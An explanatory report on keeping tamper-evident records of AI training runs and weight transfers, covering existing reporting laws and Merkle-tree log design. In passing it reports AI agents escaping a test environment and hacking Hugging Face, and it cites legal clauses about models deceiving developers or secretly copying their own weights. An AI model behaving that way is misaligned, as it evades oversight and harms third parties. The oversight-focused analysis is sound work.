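# Recording and verifying AI training runs and model-weight transfers without enforcement powers

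## What would be recorded, and what use is a record that cannot stop anything?

Oversight by record is an approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI) in which a body such as a regulator, international agency or hired auditor logs the largest computations that produce AI models and the movements of the finished models, then checks both against other evidence. In a record-only regime, that body cannot halt a computation or block a movement. A gated regime requires approval before a computation or movement can go ahead, or lets an authority halt it midway. No record-only regime for AI appears to operate in full so far, though there are a few prototypes, many proposals, and laws under which developers report part of the same information.

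The operator, which technical papers usually call the "prover", runs the chips or holds the models and makes the log entries. The verifier checks the entries. Their interests conflict even when the operator is honest. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, and states fear other states will find weak points in their industrial or military systems. A log that required operators to hand over their models would have little chance of acceptance, so the designs mostly use short fingerprints of files.

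### Runs, weights and hashes

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, its weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. A training run is the computation that produces or changes the weights. The chips process data in a great many batches and adjust the weights slightly after each one.

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A total is different from a speed, and the two are easy to confuse because engineers quote chip speeds in FLOP per second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) keeps them apart by purpose. The total measures how much work a customer has done over a period, which is what matters for a threshold on training runs, while the speed measures the capacity available at a given moment. For cloud providers, who rent out chips, the paper gives this formula:

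FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

A worked example with round numbers will be useful. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days. The speed is the one achieved, so it already includes utilization (a chip with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 would reach it at 40%). A hundred days are 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, and so:

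10^5 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = 8.64 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 240 million chip-hours, the unit data centers use for their own bookkeeping. The run produces a model with 1 terabyte of weights. A cluster of this size is within the range engineers are already considering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) requires its proposed monitoring device to work at a scale of about 100,000 chips and beyond.

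During a run, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the training of deep-learning models, the checkpoint at the start of each stretch of training also contains the optimizer state (what the training algorithm carries over from one step to the next) and the state of the procedure that varies the training data. A verifier needs both to restart the computation from that point and compare results.

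A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. A common type is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file, so the hash of a 1-terabyte model fits on one line of text. An operator who publishes a hash commits to that exact file without revealing its contents. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the verifier holds only hashes, and the operator keeps the underlying data, ready to produce it in a secure facility when the verifier challenges an entry.

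### What an entry would look like

There is no agreed form for such a log. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers the closest thing to a template. It proposes that each AI company keep a database of everything its chips do, including serving customers. For research and development, each entry would record the job's chip-hours, owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, with pointers to other jobs it started. One illustrative entry is a job of 96,000 chip-hours, which would take the example cluster 58 minutes.

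The following entry is invented. It fills in most of those fields for the example cluster and adds a site, a total in FLOP, and hashes.

| Field | Sample entry for a training run |
|---|---|
| Operator and site | Company A, data center 1 |
| Person responsible | Head of training, by name, with signature |
| Chips | 100,000, with type and list of serial numbers |
| Dates | 1 March to 8 June 2027 (100 days) |
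| Chip-hours | 240 million |
| Total computation | 8.64 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Starting weights | None (trained from scratch) |
| Code and data | One hash for each |
| Checkpoints | 100 hashes, one per day |
| Final weights | Hash 7b2e…90d4, 1 terabyte |

The line for starting weights matters because a short run that begins from an existing model builds on all the computation that went into that model. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry of models in which the recorded total can include the computation used for every earlier model that served as an input.

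A movement of weights needs fewer fields:

| Field | Sample entry for a weight transfer |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash 7b2e…90d4 |
| Size | 1 terabyte |
| Sender | Company A, data center 1 |
| Receiver | Company B, data center 2 |
| Time | 12 June 2027, 14:05:00 to 14:06:20 UTC |
| Authorization | Name and role of the approving officer, with reason |
| Receipt | Hash computed by the receiver on arrival |

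The same hash appears in both entries, linking the file in the second data center to the run, the dates and the responsible person in the first. Authorization means the company's own approval, because a record-only regime doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

There is less precedent for recording transfers than for recording training runs. Harack and colleagues describe a related idea, a ledger in which each chip records the hash of every model loaded into its memory and the time of loading. The ledger would show that a model had arrived somewhere, but not the route it took. They are unsure whether the ledger could be secured without trusting a secret key inside the chip.

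Computing and storing the hashes is the easy part. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that records signed hashes of the dataset, the trained model and its performance figures, and lets a verifier upload any of these files to check it against the recorded hash. The prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, which use far less compute than a 10^26 FLOP training run.

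### Integrity, accuracy and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered or removed entries since the operator made them. It is accurate if the entries are true, and complete if no entries are missing. A log can have any one of these properties without the other two, so it is a mistake to treat them all as "reliability", as people tend to do.

Suppose Company A logs 4 × 10^26 FLOP for its run, less than half the real total, and publishes a hash of the entry within a minute. For years afterwards, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the entry has not been changed, but not that the figure was correct. Or suppose every entry is true, but the company has a second cluster abroad that never appears in the log. Checks of the existing entries will all succeed without revealing the second cluster.

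*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that audits outsourced training by checking the integrity and accuracy of the records separately. To check integrity, it uses matching hashes to confirm that the stored records are the original ones. To check accuracy, the client then has part of the computation redone and compares the result with the record. The integrity check has to come first because redoing a computation proves nothing if someone may have swapped the records.

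Completeness is harder to check, because inspecting a log cannot reveal what was never recorded in it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking whether declared uses of large-scale computing were as claimed from checking for undeclared uses, which could take place during spare time at a known data center or in an unknown one. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives company auditors much the same two tasks. They would check that the computing they can see follows the claimed allocation and that no other computing is hidden from them.

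*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment in which a gap in a record was easier to detect than a falsehood. A monitor was fitted to recordings of the electric current that a chip draws during permitted work. When the recordings left out the chip's idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of later idle time. When the operator had secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training later and raise no alarm on declared work. This result may not carry over to logs, because the gap was detected by an instrument that was measuring the chip's current. A missing log entry goes unnoticed unless there is an outside measurement to compare the log with.

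A log that the operator fills in and nobody checks can therefore ensure integrity at most. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

### Four uses, and who would have to act

The same information can be used for a gate or only for a record. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a gate in which developers notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out chips check the notice before granting access. Without that check, the notices would form a record-only regime. Harack and colleagues describe a stronger gate, in which chips stay locked until an authority signs a licence for a specific training plan, though they call the mechanism speculative.

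Unlike a gate, a record has an effect only if somebody reads it and has both a reason and the means to respond. Who that is depends on what the record is used for.

Early warning is the most obvious use and the one most sensitive to timing. An entry made on the first day of the example run leaves 99 days for a response. Dean and Larsen suggest public disclosures every two weeks. If a run began on the first day of such a period, the cluster would have done 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 14% of the run, before the first disclosure, which would still leave plenty of time to respond. Transfers are much faster. Cankaya and colleagues describe a link of 100 gigabits per second as typical for the edge of a data center, and at full speed a terabyte crosses it in 80 seconds. A warning about a transfer can therefore realistically concern only what the receiver does next. Any response to a warning would have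 to come from a government that has legal powers from some other source, the operator's own board, or a rival company or state that changes its plans on the news.

A record can deter an operator from a run or transfer only if the operator expects exposure to bring consequences from courts, regulators, investors, customers or other states. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their figures through channels that carry penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures, and expect that chief executives would then check their own companies more closely. Speed matters less for deterrence. Harack and colleagues, writing about AI-enabled weapons, think that verification even years after the fact might deter some misuse, but add that states might trust a system that allows such delays much less. Baker and colleagues observe that malicious actors may care little about rules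 nobody enforces. A record seems most likely to deter companies that have a reputation and share price to protect, and least likely to deter a determined state.

Attribution means tracing a model to the people responsible for it. If an unknown copy turns up on a server and its hash is 7b2e…90d4, investigators can use the log to trace it to Company A's run and every recorded recipient. The log does not show which of them the copy came from. Even a slight alteration changes the hash, so investigators would need other ways to recognize an altered copy. Prosecutors and courts would have to act on the finding, or foreign ministries if the recipient is in another country.

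Of the uses for such a record, reconstructing an incident depends least on outsiders. Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After an event like that, investigators need to know which weights were running, which training run produced them and where other copies are. The operator usually wants this information too and can act on it alone by withdrawing or retraining the model, though a regulator or outside evaluator may be needed to make sure it does.

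Reconstruction does need the files behind the hashes. One hundred daily checkpoints of the example model take up at least 100 terabytes, so operators have reason to delete them. *SciCheck* keeps only the segments drawn for checking and at most one epoch (one pass through the data) of other checkpoints. The hash of a deleted checkpoint stays in the log, but nobody can learn anything about the model from it.

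### Who proposes such records, and why in 2026

Much of the technical work comes from researchers on AI verification, a field that Cankaya and colleagues say emerged recently. They point to three major works: the report by Baker and colleagues, the report by Harack and colleagues, and a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on ways to verify international agreements about AI development. Arms-control specialists also take part. Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute helped write the Harack report.

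Few proponents want a record for its own sake. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, presents verified disclosures as a first step toward "pacing", or deliberately delaying the date at which AI systems reach a given level of capability. He argues that developers can evade almost any limit by using computing that nobody monitors, so limits can't be very effective until verified records exist. There is also an argument for keeping recording separate from enforcement. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, because such tools could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A record that cannot stop anything carries less of that risk, though it still gathers sensitive information in one place.

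Interest grew quickly during 2026. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject held by the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, according to FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if the need arose. By August, the general press was covering the engineers, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026).

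The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September that the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI systems to build their successors had hardened his views. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could verify safety practices and report incidents. In December, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor's task is to monitor model safety, which is quite different from keeping a log of training runs and weight transfers.

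Verification technology lags behind the demand for it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators would be able to get around both chip-based checks and external monitoring devices until research had made substantial progress. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were still not ready to deploy. He concluded that a treaty to pause training would, for now, probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

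## What must developers already report about training runs and model weights?

The largest AI developers must already give regulators some of the information in the sample log entries, though most of what they report is about who they are and how they manage risk. Of the most relevant laws in force or enacted by December 2026, only the European Union's (EU) requires developers to give notice that a model has passed a given amount of training. California, New York and Illinois use the size of a training run to decide which companies their laws cover, and require those companies to report risk assessments and accidents. None of the four laws requires developers to report copying a model's weights from one place to another.

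### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The example cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 28 hours. If the company started counting the two weeks only then, its notice could arrive on day 16, with 15% of the run complete. The second trigger matters because developers reserve chips long before they use them, so a company that had planned the run properly would have known before it began that the model would reach the threshold.

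The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means including an estimate of the total computation. The provider must also keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing resources and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties concern models for the EU market, so a company that trained a model purely for its own research might not have to give notice.

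The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The regime therefore goes beyond record-keeping, but nobody needs the Commission's approval to start a training run, and officials can choose whether to check any particular FLOP figure.

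On weights, the Act requires developers to maintain adequate cybersecurity and promptly report serious incidents, which it defines by their harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment, or by breaches of fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice for these models goes further by committing signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including the exfiltration (unauthorized copying) of weights from the company's systems. Its security measures also include a registry of the devices and locations that hold an unreleased model's weights. The registry stays inside the company, but it is probably the closest thing in current practice to a record of where weights are.

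### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. However, the law doesn't require developers to disclose the total to anyone. Before releasing a model, they must publish a transparency report with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

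Developers don't need to write a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. They may well mention a new model, but the law doesn't require them to give its size or training dates.

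A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under one clause, unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the 1-terabyte example model and used it quietly for a year, Company A would owe California no report under that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. An AI system that secretly copied out its own weights might fall under this second clause even if nobody was injured, provided that the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

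The law's whistleblower chapter defines an incident more broadly, so that it also covers a theft of weights that damages property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not change the company's duty to report.

California law requires no one to verify the reports the state receives. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no inspectors and requires no outside audit. The Attorney General can sue a large developer over a missing report or a materially false statement about risk, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The legislature seems to have recognized part of the problem, since it told the Department of Technology, when recommending updates to the law's definitions, to consider whether anyone other than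 the developer could verify that a model is covered.

It is also uncertain how closely a filing reflects what a company does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". The two documents needn't contradict each other, but a regulator who sees only the one written for the law would have trouble telling whether they do.

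New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's 10^26 threshold and quarterly summaries, and copies its clause on weights word for word. It gives developers less time than California does to report an incident. They must report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to believe that it has.

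An earlier version would have covered many more thefts. The National Law Review says its reportable incidents included theft, inadvertent release, unauthorized access and "escape of model weights". The law firm Willkie (2025) adds that an incident short of critical harm counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. A regulator could reasonably have argued that the theft of a leading model met that test on the day it happened. Under the final text, the regulator has to wait for a death or an injury unless another clause applies.

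New York has one provision on the movement of models that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. A sale of the example model to Company B would therefore be recorded at a public office, but copying the weights to Company B's data center under a licence would not, because ownership would not change. The office can prescribe what else the statement contains, which might allow it to ask about training runs or the location of weights without a new law.

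The final New York law does not require a third-party audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois added that requirement in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, so its clause on weights is probably just as narrow. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and send the agency regular summaries of risks from internal use.

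The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 and recur every year. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own published safety framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Since the framework has to cover cybersecurity, an auditor might well examine how a company controls access to its weights. That still falls short of checking a list of training runs against the chips that performed them, and an auditor can confirm that a company follows its framework without learning how many runs there were.

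### The American order that covered possession of weights

For about fifteen months, the US federal government had a reporting rule that resembled the sample log more closely than any of these state laws do. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government require information from industry. Companies had to report ongoing or planned training of models above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected those weights.

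Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP per second and a sufficiently fast internal network had to report its location and total computing power. The example cluster would exceed the computing threshold, since it achieves 10^20 FLOP per second in actual use and clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Reports on possession would have shown who held the weights at intervals, but not how they got them. If Company B held the example model in June but not in March, the government could infer that a transfer happened between those dates, but would not know the day or the route. A copy that Company B received and passed on within the quarter might never appear in the reports. Two dated lists of holders would still have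 given the government grounds to ask questions, and no current American law produces such lists.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The revocation also ended the cluster reports, which were the most useful part for checking completeness, because a verifier who knows how much computing power exists can ask how it has been used.

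### A voluntary accord and proposals for more

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 commits its signatories to an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The reported terms do not require notice of training runs or records of weight transfers. An auditor with broad access could examine both, but what the auditor examines and publishes depends largely on the signatories.

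The most detailed proposal for a register is *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that each country keep a confidential database of its most capable models. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly and review its entry twice a year. Each entry would list the computation used for training, retraining and post-training, the number of parameters, the type and origin of the data, a general description of the hardware, and the security standards protecting the model. It would also state whether the model is open-source, which is the closest the proposal comes to recording where weights have gone.

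The registry would not require licensing, and McKernon and colleagues explicitly reject including mandatory standards in it. It would rely on fines set as a percentage of turnover and on a rule that other businesses use only registered models. That rule makes customers do some of the checking, but it works only for models that have customers. An abandoned run, or a model the developer kept for its own research, would never reach the registry. To reduce paperwork, developers could also group related models into families and keep information up to date only for the most capable members. This would be convenient for a regulator, but an investigator trying to trace a particular copy would miss the variants.

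The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published 23 recommendations on the automation of AI research in August 2026. It wants Congress to legislate on incident reporting and on transparency about how companies manage the risks, and the Commerce Department to keep track of sales of American chips. It also recommends that government agencies agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. It does not recommend a register of training runs or weight transfers, but it does recommend a fully verifiable data center, where engineers could test the technology such a register would need.

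Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for federal legislation, beginning with risk assessments. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have to carry out these assessments before training an advanced model or using it internally. If a regulator received the assessments before training, the American authorities would again have advance notice of large runs. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, lists two further duties: public disclosure of serious incidents and adversarial testing of how well companies protect their weights.

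This plan goes beyond record-keeping. In the version that La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarizes, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. The reporting parts could be adopted without this power, and an episode in the same essay suggests what they would add. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The public knows this because Amodei announced it. None of the three state laws requires a company to report when it plans to start a run, so a rival could have moved one forward by six weeks without having to report it.

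The value of these reports depends on who checks them. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but can't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Hot Air objects to the checkers, whom it expects to come from organizations tied to Anthropic and its investors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier federal proposal from Anthropic that partly addressed this objection with a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not simply pick the most lenient. Assigning evaluators does not make a report harder to game, but that problem is easier to solve for a log than for a risk assessment, because a FLOP total or a list of recipients is either right or wrong.

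### Which fields nobody collects

The table compares the fields of the sample log with what each regime collects. Illinois shares a column with California because the main requirement it adds is an audit. The White House Accord has no column because its reported terms cover none of these fields. "On request" means the company keeps the information until the authority asks for it.

The regimes described here leave out the log information that would be most useful for tracing a model. None of them, including the revoked order and the proposed registry, collects a hash of any file, so an investigator with an unknown copy would have no reported hash to compare it with. They also don't collect the time of a transfer, the name of the person who approved it, or confirmation that the right file arrived.

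| Field in the sample log | EU AI Act | California, Illinois | New York | 2023 order (revoked) | Registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, with major owners | Yes | Yes |
| Site | No | No | Company offices only | Location of large clusters | No |
| Person responsible | No | No | Company contacts only | No | No |
| Chips | Computing resources, on request | No | No | Total power of large clusters | General description |
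| Dates | Training time, on request | No | No | Ongoing or planned training | No |
| Total computation | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Threshold only | Threshold only | Threshold only | Yes |
| Starting weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Code and data | Description of data, on request | No | No | No | Description of data |
| Hashes of checkpoints and final weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sender and receiver of weights | No | No | New owner, if ownership changes | Owners and holders when reporting | No |
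| Time and size of transfer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Authorization of transfer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Receipt (hash on arrival) | No | No | No | No | No |

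## How can a log be built so that later changes show?

None of the reporting regimes described so far collects a hash, so an operator could rewrite its records before an inspection and the regulator would have nothing to compare them with. Engineers solved this problem for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. RFC 6962 (2013) and its successor RFC 9162 (2021), both from the Internet Engineering Task Force, specify a tamper-evident log, in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion. The same method would work for training runs and weight transfers. No one appears to have built such a log for large training runs, so its size and speed mostly have to be calculated rather than measured.

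### From single entries to a chain

The operator writes each entry in a fixed format and then computes its 32-byte hash. The format is fixed because even an extra space changes the hash. Keeping the hashes next to the entries offers little protection, since anyone who can alter an entry can also replace its hash.

In a hash chain, the operator computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so a change to entry 3 alters its hash and every hash after it. A verifier who has kept only the latest hash can then detect a change to any earlier entry.

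Chains are slow to check, however. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the operator must supply 32 bytes for each of the 999,997 entries after it, and the verifier must recompute every link. A single proof therefore takes about 32 megabytes, which is tolerable for an occasional check but wasteful for thousands of them.

### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

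Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit hashes. The combined hash of two hashes is the last two digits of 3 times the left hash plus 7 times the right hash. Company A has eight entries, and entry 3, whose hash is 30, records the transfer of the example model to Company B.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Eight entries | 12, 47, 30, 86, 17, 09, 74, 58 |
| Four pairs | 65, 92, 14, 28 |
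| Two halves | 39, 38 |
| Root | 83 |

The first pair, for example, gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, which becomes 65.

Suppose a verifier holds the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. Company A supplies the entry and three other hashes: 86 (its neighbor), 65 (the pair to its left) and 38 (the other half of the tree). The verifier hashes the entry to get 30 and works upward:

- 3 × 30 + 7 × 86 = 692, which becomes 92
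- 3 × 65 + 7 × 92 = 839, which becomes 39
- 3 × 39 + 7 × 38 = 383, which becomes 83

The result matches the root. RFC 9162 calls these three hashes an inclusion proof (RFC 6962 calls them an audit path). If Company A later changed the receiver in entry 3 and the entry's hash became 31, the same steps would give 95, 60 and 46, and the verifier would know that the entry was not the original.

With two-digit hashes, Company A could easily find a false entry that also hashes to 30, but nobody can feasibly do this with 32-byte hashes. The two specifications also add different markers to entries and to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that an operator can't pass off a pair as an entry.

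Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the chain.

The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. After publishing the signed root, the operator can't easily deny having vouched for those eight entries in that order.

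### Showing that the log has only grown

A log's root changes whenever the operator adds an entry, so a new root does not in itself suggest tampering. The verifier needs to know that the new log contains the whole old log, unchanged, with any new entries at the end. The operator can show this with a consistency proof, without sending the entries.

Suppose Company A published a root when the log had six entries. The specifications divide a log of six into a group of four and a group of two, whose hashes here are 39 and 14. The old root was therefore 15, the last two digits of 3 × 39 + 7 × 14 = 215. To prove that the log of eight extends the log of six, Company A sends three hashes: 39, 14 and 28 (the hash of the two new entries). The verifier combines 39 and 14 to get the old root, 15, then combines 14 and 28 to get 38, and 39 and 38 to get the new root, 83. Both roots depend on the same hashes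 for the first six entries, so those entries haven't changed. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

This protection begins only when the operator publishes a root. If Company A publishes one root a day, it can rewrite or drop that day's entries until it publishes the root. A root is so small that there is no technical reason to wait that long. Publishing every minute would shorten this period to less than the 80 seconds that the example transfer takes.

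### Different logs for different readers

An operator could get around all of these proofs by keeping two logs. Company A might show its own government a log in which entry 3 is a transfer to Company B, and show a foreign regulator a log in which entry 3 is a copy between Company A's data centers. The first log has root 83 and the second has root 46. Company A signs both, and the government and the foreign regulator each receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs for the log they see.

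The regulators will discover the deception as soon as they compare roots. They will have Company A's signatures on two different roots for a log of eight entries, which an honestly kept log could not produce. If one regulator's copy has eight entries and the other's has nine, they can ask for a consistency proof, which Company A will be unable to supply. Company A can't repair the split by adding entries, because the earlier entries will still differ. To avoid exposure, it would have to prevent the regulators from ever comparing roots.

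RFC 6962 relies on readers to compare roots in this way, which it calls gossip, and RFC 9162 does not define the method. Appointing witnesses is more dependable. These are independent bodies that collect every root, check that it extends the last one they saw, and add their own signatures. Verifiers reject any root that lacks enough of these signatures.

The number of signatures verifiers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are five witnesses and verifiers require four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If verifiers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both roots accepted. However, with the four-signature rule, the log would stop if two witnesses were offline at once.

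For AI, the witnesses might include a university, a foreign regulator and a rival company. None of them would need to see the entries, but they would learn how many there were and when the log grew. A rival might find that useful, so operators would probably want a say in choosing the witnesses.

### Secret files and reliable dates

Publishing a hash commits the operator to a file without revealing it, as long as nobody can guess the file's contents. Nobody can guess a terabyte of weights, but the name of a receiver is much easier to guess. If only 200 companies could plausibly have received the model, a rival can hash all 200 names and see which result matches the log. A total computation written to three significant figures, and known to lie between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, has only about 1,800 possible values, so it can be found the same way.

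To prevent this, the operator hashes the field together with a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret. Without the salt, nobody can check a guess at the name. When the operator has to reveal the name, it gives the verifier the name and the salt, and the verifier checks that they produce the recorded hash. The operator can't claim afterwards that it had recorded a different name, because it would need to find another name and salt with the same hash. If each field has its own salt, the operator can reveal the date of a transfer without revealing the receiver.

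If the hash of the weights is salted, an investigator who finds a copy of the model on a server needs the salt to match it to the hash, whereas they could match it to a plain hash without anyone's help. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the salted hash and give the salt to the verifier in confidence.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft about agreements between rival states, describes a design centered on commitments. As with the monitoring device described earlier, the verifier would hold only hashes of a data center's network traffic and check random samples later. One rule that Cankaya says states might adopt would have developers commit every checkpoint, and the training data used between checkpoints, to at least one independent body.

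According to the draft, a failed match does not show its cause, which might be cheating, faulty software or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. A Merkle tree can help narrow down the cause. If the operator divides the 1-terabyte model into a million pieces of 1 megabyte and records the root of a tree built over them, the verifier can trace a mismatch to particular pieces. A mismatch is more likely to be an accident if it affects one piece than if it affects all million.

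The dates in a log need separate evidence. If nobody outside Company A has seen its log's roots, the company could write 100 days of entries in one afternoon, date them as it liked and sign them all. A trusted timestamp prevents this. Under RFC 3161 (2001), the operator sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together without seeing the file. Witnesses who date their signatures do much the same.

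A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time. If Company A gets a timestamp on day 50 for the hash of its day-50 checkpoint, it can't later substitute a checkpoint from day 90. But the file might be much older than its timestamp. To rule that out for a log entry, the verifier can publish a random number each morning and require operators to include it in that day's entries. Together, the timestamp and the random number establish when the operator made the entry, but not when the event it records took place. A company could still copy its weights in May and log the transfer in June with the wrong date, and the entry's timestamp would be correct.

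### A working prototype

*AIBoMGen* reports some measurements of the overhead of signed records. In this prototype, a platform separate from the developer runs the training job and records it as a neutral observer. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, but can't run other code on the platform's machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and notes the software and computing resources used. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, lists them in a standard format called an AI bill of materials, and signs the list. A verifier can check single files or have the platform check everything in storage.

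The researchers tested it on a computer with one consumer graphics chip. Producing the record took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, regardless of how long the training took. That added 3% to a 13-second job and less than 0.2% to a 231-second job.

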